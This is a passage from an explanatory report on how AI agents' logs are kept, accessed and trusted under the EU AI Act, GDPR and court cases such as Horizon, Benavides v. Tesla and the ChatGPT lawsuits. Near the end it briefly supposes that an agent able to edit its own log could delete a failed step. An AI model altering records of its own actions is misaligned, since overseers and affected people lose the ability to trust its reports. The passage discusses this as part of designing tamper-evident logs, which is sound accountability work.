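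The article protects some evidence, though it does not mention logs. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, the software firm would have to tell the authorities before replacing the agent's language model, because the replacement could prevent anyone from rerunning the rejected applications on the original.

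But incident logs have no separate retention period, so early entries could pass the six-month minimum during a slow investigation. The duty to report also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the hotel chain may never compare its rejection rates across groups.

### Who may read the logs?

The Act gives access to logs mainly to public authorities.

| Who asks | What they can obtain | Condition |
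|---|---|---|
| Competent national authority | Logs that the provider controls | A reasoned request |
| Market surveillance authority | The provider's documentation and the data sets it used to develop the system | Necessary for the authority's tasks |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | A reasoned request, if the authority needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient |
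| Body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body | Information created or kept under the Act, through the market surveillance authority | Necessary for the body's mandate |
| Affected person | An explanation from the deployer | A decision with serious effects, based on an Annex III system |

Article 21 is the main provision on access to logs, and it applies only to providers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page adds access to documentation, data sets and source code, but not logs. If only the hotel chain holds the log, the authority must therefore rely on more general powers. Deployers must cooperate with authorities, and Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to AI systems and their deployers. That regulation lets authorities demand relevant documents and data, so they can probably obtain the chain's log too.

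The European Commission's AI Office alone usually supervises the provider when one company or corporate group makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it, as when a large AI developer sells its own recruitment tool. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can order the company to explain its system and to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and can fine it for disobeying.

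An order of this kind could preserve logs beyond the minimum period if the AI Office issues it before the company deletes them. The AI Office can impose fines for five years after an infringement. If a company deletes its logs after six months, the AI Office can still punish the conduct for another four and a half years but may no longer be able to prove it. The national authority remains responsible for the hotel chain's own copy of the log, unless the chain belongs to the same group as the provider.

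An equality body that suspects the agent of discriminating has to ask the market surveillance authority for information, and the authority must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. Logs kept under Articles 19 and 26 seem to count as information maintained under the Act. The equality body also keeps any power it has under other laws to question the hotel chain directly. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the agent.

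Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, request only data that they strictly need, and delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose. An applicant who sues two years later therefore can't count on the authority still having a copy of the log or being free to share it.

### Does the right to an explanation reach the logs?

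Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the hotel chain itself. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of any Annex III system except one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

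Article 86 does not require the hotel chain to hand over a log entry, or even to consult the log before it answers. The chain might reply that the agent scored the applicant 54, that the threshold was 60, and that a gap in the applicant's employment history lowered the score. That explanation could well be clear and meaningful enough. If the agent had actually lowered the score after reading about the applicant's illness, a good log would at least show that it had opened the blog post, but Article 86 gives the applicant no right to see the log.

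The chain may also have obtained its explanation by asking the agent, and that explanation could be wrong without anyone at the chain knowing. The applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can compare the explanation with the log. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85, which creates the right to complain, does not entitle the complainant to see the evidence. Data protection law may give the applicant access to some of the same information.

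The Act therefore gives unequal support to the two grounds for demanding an account. The hotel chain can usually read the log, while the applicant receives a description written by the party whose conduct is in question.

### When the duties begin

The logging rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the date moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were behind schedule.

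Article 12 may not apply to every regulated product, even after the later date. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including those on logging, where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Machinery is now largely outside the Act, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

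Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline lets the provider keep selling identical copies. The software firm could sell its first screening agent in November 2027 and supply the same design to new employers in 2030 without adding a log.

The exemption, in Article 111, frees deployers as well as providers from nearly the whole Act. Applicants rejected by an exempt agent would therefore apparently have no right to an explanation under Article 86 either. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. From then on, a city council that used the same agent as the hotel chain would have to keep logs even if the chain did not.

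Whether an agent sold before the deadline stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change, and agents are updated far more often than most products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as whether the system is "substantially modified", and the preamble to the original Act also treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. But the Act defines a substantial modification partly by what the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. An agent sold before the deadline may never have had that assessment. Giving the agent a new language model could well be a significant change, while fixing a spelling mistake in its emails presumably is not. An exempt provider has no duty under the Act to keep the record of versions that would prove such a change.

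It is also unclear when Articles 73 and 86 take effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement applies only to Chapter III of the Act. Articles 73 (on incidents) and 86 (on explanations) are in Chapter IX, which follows the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. The exemption for systems already on the market also supports a later start. The more natural reading is that an applicant rejected in December 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 86.

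### What the Act leaves open for agents

The EU AI Act defines AI systems broadly enough to include agents, but its record-keeping articles do not mention agents. The Digital Omnibus lists "agentic AI" under a catch-all code for emerging technologies. Organisations that want to assess AI systems under the Act use such codes to state which types of system they are competent to assess, so the code does not affect what an agent must log.

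A screening agent could arguably satisfy Article 12 by recording its inputs and scores, without recording which other agent it had asked for help or whose authority it was using. Article 12 also does not require a record of misunderstandings and changes of control between staff and the system. The proposal on the interaction-trace gap would add such a record.

Agents are also hard to classify under a law that sorts systems by their intended purpose, because many companies sell general office agents that can both draft letters and sort CVs. If the hotel chain uses such an agent to screen applicants, it may change the agent's intended purpose and make the agent a high-risk system. If so, the chain becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties, which include making sure that the agent can keep logs.

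The original seller normally has to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of sale could therefore leave the chain responsible for building a log into software that it did not write and cannot inspect. A manager who asks an office agent to "pick the best ten" from a folder of CVs is unlikely to know about these rules.

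Outside the high-risk categories, the Act lets whoever builds or uses an agent decide whether to keep logs. The heating agent in the burst-pipe case probably falls outside those categories, because the Digital Omnibus excludes systems used solely for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. If so, the neighbour could not rely on the Product Liability Directive's presumption about products that lack legally required logging.

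Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 prescribes no format. Ten employers could keep ten incompatible logs, and an equality body would have to work out what each field meant before comparing them. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, so a log can comply with it without being an audit trail. Article 15 requires a system to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, but an employee of the hotel chain with permission to edit the log is not an unauthorised third party. Falsifying an entry would presumably still breach the duty to keep the logs.

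### The draft standards

Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. Two relevant drafts have reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote.

The draft prEN 18229-1 is the first part of a European framework on trustworthy AI and deals with logging. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is not specific to any sector, so it would cover both hiring agents and medical devices. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) listing shows that the draft went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025, and was not yet a harmonised standard.

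Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, the software firm has to choose its own log fields and be ready to justify them. Following the standard remains voluntary after publication, so a field listed in the standard would not automatically become legally required.

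ISO/IEC 24970 is an international draft on the same subject, which the European bodies are also processing as a possible European standard. It sets out common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model for logged events. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) listing gave 20 November 2025 as the date the draft was submitted to enquiry and 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date. If it were published that day, providers of Annex III systems would have 171 days to adapt before their duties begin.

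The European standards organisations have tried to catch up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that their technical board adopted exceptional measures for key AI standards in October 2025. If the enquiry vote is positive, a draft can be published without the usual formal vote. Small groups of experts already active in the work will finalise the texts. These measures save time but remove a later opportunity to object for organisations such as trade unions, which represent many of the people affected by hiring and management systems. Separately, the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 12.

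### Older and foreign rules

European financial law sets more precise logging duties than the AI Act. Since 2018, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive has required firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Detailed rules under the directive prescribe the format of these records and require firms to keep them for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum. The records include codes for the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision, and firms must synchronise their clocks with a common reference time.

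Regulators need this precision because, after a sudden fall in prices, they may have to combine the records of dozens of firms to find out whose orders came first. They could not do that if each firm chose its own fields and the firms' clocks disagreed. Investigators face much the same problem when agents from different companies have worked on one task, but the AI Act requires neither common fields nor synchronised clocks. Trading records are easier to standardise, because an order has a price, a quantity and a time, whereas an agent's actions can take almost any form.

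China already has logging duties written specifically for AI. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, have required providers to keep logs in accordance with other Chinese laws. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider may supply it after making the user responsible for labelling, but must keep logs for at least six months, including a record of who received the content. These logs mainly help the authorities trace the user, and are much less useful for questioning the provider about how its system behaved.

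California has a rule that covers the hotel chain's situation more directly. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the inputs and outputs of decisions. The rule does not require a system to generate a log. Still, a hotel in Los Angeles must already keep an applicant's score for four years. For a hotel in Lisbon, the AI Act's duty to keep its agent's logs does not start until December 2027, and the hotel may then be able to delete them after six months.

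## Who holds the records, and who can make the holder release them?

A duty to keep logs does little for someone who can't get them. The applicant whom the hotel's agent rejected and the customer whose health note went to the courier both have this problem, because other people hold the evidence. Who holds it, and for how long, depends mostly on how companies set up their software and contracts.

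### What each party has after one email

Suppose the retailer runs the harness on its own servers, rents the language model from an AI company and sends email through a commercial service. Once the agent has emailed the courier, the evidence is in several places.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that went into the model and the text that came out, including the customer's record | Independent confirmation that the email went out, and the name of whoever gave the agent its task | Often one or two months |
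| Retailer (deployer) | The harness log, the standing instructions and the database log | Anything the harness did not record, and the model's internal workings | As long as it chooses, within data protection law |
| Email service (tool operator) | The sender, the recipient and the time of delivery | Any reason for the email | About six months for a typical log |
| Courier | The email | Everything that happened before it arrived | Until someone deletes it |
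| Customer | Nothing, unless somebody tells them | All of the above | |

The model provider may have the fullest copy outside the retailer, because the harness sends the model everything it needs to plan the next step. But that copy is also one of the first to be deleted. In late 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for companies that built on its models let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Google's equivalent period for its Gemini models was 55 days. Anthropic could keep text that its safety systems had flagged for up to two years, and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven. The longer periods exist to catch customers who misuse a model. A polite email to a courier is unlikely to trigger a flag, so the provider would probably delete it on the normal schedule.

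OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have it retain nothing. If the retailer chose this, OpenAI would not keep a copy of the shopper's health note, but the retailer would hold the only full record of the run.

Email services tend to keep their logs longer. Microsoft's standard audit log for business customers kept entries for 180 days. If the agent sent the email on 10 January 2027, the model provider's copy could be gone by 9 February and the email service's entry by 9 July. A customer who first heard about the leak in August would depend on the retailer's log and the courier's inbox.

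OpenAI stores conversations with ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot, until the user deletes them, and then normally erases them within 30 days. A court can suspend this deletion. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI had to keep saving new data of this kind until late September.

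This distribution of evidence favours the owner. The retailer can read its log, question its staff and stop the agent without anyone's permission, so it has everything Bovens's definition of accountability requires. A customer who never hears about the email has no relationship of accountability.

Owners can also lack the log. A small shop that rents a complete agent service, instead of running its own harness, may see only a summary screen while the vendor keeps the detailed record. The shop can cancel the service, but it may have to ask the vendor what the agent did, much as the customer has to ask the shop.

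### When the accuser has the data

The Post Office Horizon affair in Britain involved ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it shows how much damage can result when one side controls a system's records. The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them answerable for losses. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors.

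A subpostmaster could print out recent transactions, but the complete audit data was on Fujitsu's systems. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts under a contract that covered a limited number each year. An accused subpostmaster had no contract with Fujitsu and had to ask the Post Office for extracts.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it. The Post Office supplied data for only part of the period, the judge let the trial go ahead, and the jury convicted her of theft. She went to prison while pregnant. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that affected about 60 branches. They recorded in a note of the meeting that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed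 Horizon's figures, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The bug probably did not cause her shortfall, because it was in a newer version of Horizon, but knowing about it would have helped her lawyers question the system's reliability.

The law of evidence added to the problem. Until 2000, an English prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence to the contrary. For a subpostmaster, that evidence was most likely in data the other side controlled.

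Fighting the Post Office alone could also be ruinous. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, defended a civil claim over about £26,000 without a lawyer, lost, and faced a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's costs. Only a joint action by 555 claimants obtained the internal records. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. After seeing that log and other documents, the judge, Peter Fraser, found in December 2019 that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose. Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024.

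Horizon produced a detailed count of every branch's money. The Post Office could present that count in court, while the subpostmasters had only their word that it was wrong. When one side can use a log that the other cannot examine, the weaker side may be worse off than if there were no log at all, because without Horizon's figures many of these prosecutions would have had little evidence.

An employer could put a worker in a similar position today. If an AI agent at the retailer recorded that an employee had approved the leaked email, and the employee denied it, the retailer would hold both the record against the employee and the data needed to check it.

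### Data that Tesla could not find

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the defendant held the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

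In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened to the most important evidence, a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers right after the crash, and Tesla's system sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company probably deleted the copy in the central database later.

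About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its central screen unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician there gave him a thumb drive and told him that the data on it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding conflicting evidence. For years, Tesla maintained that it did not have the snapshot.

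The plaintiffs got the data because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the Autopilot computer. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers collected it and hired a hacker known online for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it contained. The hacker objected that this could trigger updates that would overwrite the data, and he worked from a copy. Within minutes he found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Thadani and Siddiqui do not explain how that fits with the probable deletion.

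Both sides then relied on the same recording. It showed the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At a steady 62 miles per hour, which is about 91 feet per second, that means:

vehicle: 170 / 91 ≈ 1.9 seconds before impact

pedestrian: 116 / 91 ≈ 1.3 seconds before impact

Tesla's lawyer argued that a driver watching the road would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The recording could not settle their disagreement about what the car should have done for its driver, but without it the jury would have had to trust more of Tesla's account.

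In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the couple's losses, which it assessed at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it. That is much milder than presuming that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt its case. The jury may have judged Tesla more harshly because of the dispute over the data. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly, while Tesla called it irrelevant in a motion after the trial.

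Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the company, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). In September the plaintiffs defended the jury's findings that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). None of the cited summaries of the appeal mentions the missing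 snapshot.

The plaintiffs' evidence survived because the police had a second copy. When an agent runs on a company's servers, there is no wreck from which anyone could recover such a copy. Even for cars, this kind of recovery may no longer be possible, since the hacker said that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### A dead user's conversations

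Chatbot logs raise a harder problem, because a conversation may harm someone who took no part in it. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusions about her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). They also complain that OpenAI declined to give her estate the full chat history.

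The complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, therefore relied on conversations that Soelberg himself had posted on social media. They are good evidence that ChatGPT produced certain replies, but he was delusional when he chose which ones to post. If he stopped posting before the killing, or kept the worst exchanges to himself, the posts leave a gap in the period that matters most.

Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal case on 29 December 2025. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, while the federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). On 13 April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed the federal case to go ahead without waiting for the state case. His ruling did not settle who may read the conversations.

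Soelberg's estate may have a more direct claim to the chats than the estate of Adams, whom he killed. Soelberg was the user, and under OpenAI's terms users own their content, so his estate can argue that the chats passed to it with his other property. Adams was an affected party and owned nothing in the account, so her estate has to rely on discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other.

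Courts have begun to give affected parties some access. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions about her. Four days later, before any trial, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and said the company must also provide copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

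The latest ruling concerns publication. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. They argue that the company was negligent in not alerting the police when it closed an account of Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the conversations had not reached its threshold of an imminent and credible risk.

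On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports how she answered the company's arguments.

| OpenAI's reason for secrecy | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| Canadian police are still investigating | The police had not asked for secrecy |
| Privacy law in British Columbia | The reference was vague, the province itself opposed sealing, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in over a month |
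| The US Stored Communications Act bars disclosure of users' messages | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

Corley allowed the parties to black out operational advice on making explosives and other weapons, along with one person's name. The plaintiffs had also wanted to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, but she disagreed because how ChatGPT responded to someone who presented herself as a troubled minor was a central issue in the case. The complaints are due on the public record on 8 December, with only the redactions Corley allowed.

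Two of the three reasons for secrecy concerned other people's interests, and those people either stayed silent or took the opposite side. When a company withholds records for other people's sake, the right test seems to be whether those people support the secrecy. The test works less well if they don't know about the case, as most users of a chatbot would not.

The chats are also only part of the evidence the plaintiffs need, because they contain only what Van Rootselaar wrote and what ChatGPT replied. Whether OpenAI was negligent also depends on what its staff knew in June 2025 and how they decided not to call the police. Any record of their discussion is in the company's internal files.

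### Other people's privacy

OpenAI has made its fullest privacy argument in a group of copyright cases. News organisations that accuse it of misusing their articles asked for a sample of 20 million conversations to see how ChatGPT answers the public. OpenAI objected that almost none of these would concern the news organisations' work. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, it argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The news organisations replied that their lawyers had obeyed the confidentiality rules throughout two years of litigation.

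OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that matched. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. According to a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, the reasoning was that conversations that did not reproduce an article could still matter to OpenAI's defence, and that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls are secretly recorded, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. Stein also considered the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order to be sufficient safeguards.

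The argument that users disclosed their chats voluntarily isn't wholly convincing, because someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. The safeguards are a better answer to the privacy concern, although removing names does not always disguise a person who has described their own life in detail.

Who runs the search matters beyond copyright disputes. National Law Review points out that when the holder controls the search tools, the other side can't check whether the results are complete or test a different hypothesis. Suppose the retailer searches its log for the customer's name and truthfully reports two matches. The search would have missed the 10:02 query, the one entry that matters, if that query used an order number instead.

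Samples also suit some questions much better than others. The National Law Review gives the number of logs that OpenAI had retained as "tens of billions". If that means at least 20 billion, the sample was at most:

20 million / 20 billion = 0.1 per cent

If the sample is random, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations should turn up about 20 times, which is enough to study. But the chance that the sample includes one particular conversation is at most one in a thousand. A de-identified sample would therefore help a regulator looking for a pattern, but would be almost useless to the estate of Suzanne Adams.

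In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that covers such lawsuits. She also found that the witness OpenAI had chosen to answer questions on its behalf was not properly prepared, and that this had frustrated the questioning.

### A right to one's own data

In the European Union, an affected party can demand some records without suing. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to find out whether an organisation is processing their personal data and to receive a copy. The organisation must also tell them why it is processing the data, who receives it, where it came from and how long it expects to keep it. It normally has one month to reply, and the first copy is free. The person does not have to give a reason and may use the answer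 to prepare a claim.

The customer in the email case could use this against the retailer. The health note is personal data, and so is an entry recording that the agent sent it. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must generally name the actual recipients if the person asks, so the retailer would have to identify the courier. In *Pankki S*, decided the same year, a Finnish bank's customer asked who had looked at his file. The Court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. By the same reasoning, the retailer's customer should be able to learn that the whole record was fetched at 10:02 to answer a courier.

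If the model provider handles the data only on the retailer's behalf, the customer has to ask the retailer for it, and the provider has to help the retailer respond. If the customer asks after the provider's 30-day retention period, the data may already be gone.

When a machine has made a significant decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a person the judgment calls CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had found that the credit agency had not given CK an adequate explanation, but when CK tried to have that decision enforced, the City of Vienna refused, saying the agency had told CK enough.

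The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to CK's data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. It might be enough to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

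This helps the applicant whom the hotel's agent scored at 54. If the agent rejects everyone below 60 and no person reviews the decision, the hotel chain must explain which of the applicant's data the agent used and how. An honest answer might be that the score would have been 71 without the blog post about an illness. The chain can find this out by deleting the blog post from the stored context and rerunning the agent many times, the same method used to test an agent's explanation. Asking the agent for its reasons would be easier, but the Court's word "actually" means a merely plausible answer is not enough.

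Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger them. The Court ruled that a member state may not settle the matter in advance with such a rule. An organisation that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the organisation's interest in secrecy against the person's rights and decides how much that person may see, which may be less than the full information.

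The right has limits that matter for AI agents. It covers only the requester's own data, so the neighbour with the ruined ceiling cannot use it to get the heating agent's log, which describes somebody else's flat. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, although member states may make their own rules, so Adams's estate could not have relied on Article 15 in Europe either. The leaked email probably does not count as an automated decision about the customer, so the customer would probably get the facts of the disclosure but no explanation of the logic. The organisation also prepares the copy itself, and the requester usually cannot compare it with the log, though a national authority with its own powers under the AI Act or the GDPR may be able to.

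### Security, rivals and access by invitation

Holders also refuse access on security grounds. An agent's log may contain passwords and internal addresses, and an attacker could learn from it which requests the safety checks caught and which they missed. These risks are a serious reason not to publish a whole log, but a much weaker reason to refuse a customer the entries about that customer, or to refuse an investigator who is bound to secrecy. A security exception can be narrow, as in Corley's order, which let the parties remove instructions for making weapons and released most of the rest. Some of the danger also passes with time, because a password no longer needs protecting once the retailer has changed it.

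AI developers also argue that openness would speed up their rivals and so increase the danger to everyone, an argument few other companies could make. Anthropic used it in 2026 when it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff. METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its researchers worked from mid-August to late October and wrote a report of about 100 pages.

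No law required Anthropic to give this access, and the company gave it on the condition that it could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

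Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. METR replied that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

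McCandlish's argument deserves some weight. If AI is speeding up AI research, a precise account of how would be valuable to every competitor, and nobody could take it back after publication. But Anthropic would have had a commercial motive to remove the same passages even if publishing them had been safe, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons.

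METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach that view because it had read a private version of the risk report. It takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, and it depends on them to invite it back.

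METR saw more than a lawsuit usually produces, and saw it before anyone had proved any harm. But Anthropic itself decided what to keep secret, even though the evidence concerned how fast one of the world's leading AI developers is moving. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a €10 phone contract, a credit agency that wants to withhold its reasons from someone must show them to an authority or a court, which decides. An independent referee could have read the full report and judged each redaction without publishing anything that would help a rival.

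## How can outsiders trust records kept by the party they are judging?

Suppose the customer sues and a court orders the retailer to produce its log. The entry for 10:03 now records an email containing only an address. The courier's copy also contains the health note, so one of the two records is wrong. The retailer has controlled the log since the morning of the email.

Someone at the retailer could have changed or deleted the entry, or set up the harness so that it never wrote one. This is plausible, since in the Horizon affair Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The EU AI Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so even a high-risk system's log may be a file that staff can edit.

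Agents may also be able to tamper with records, since many can edit files. An agent that can write to its own log could delete a failed step while tidying up its work. The simplest precaution is to have the harness write the log through an account the agent cannot use. The people who run the harness could still alter the log, and they are the people an outsider has most reason to doubt.

### Chaining the entries together

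Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. Companies sell it to firms that must keep records by law. Most commercial products enforce the rule with software on ordinary hard disks, so an insider with access to the disks can still rewrite the log. An outsider who receives a copy of the log can't tell from the copy whether this has happened.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable from the log itself. Each entry carries a hash computed from its own text and from the hash before it:

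C_n = H(C_(n−1) ‖ X_n)

Here X_n is the nth entry, C_n is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. In a toy version with two-digit hashes, a number stands for the text of each entry, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
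| 10:02, query for the full record | 31 | 7 × 0 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
| 10:03, email with address and health note | 58 | 7 × 31 + 58 = 275 | 75 |
| 10:04, enquiry closed | 12 | 7 × 75 + 12 = 537 | 37 |

Suppose an employee later removes the health note from the second entry, which changes its number from 58 to 50. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets:

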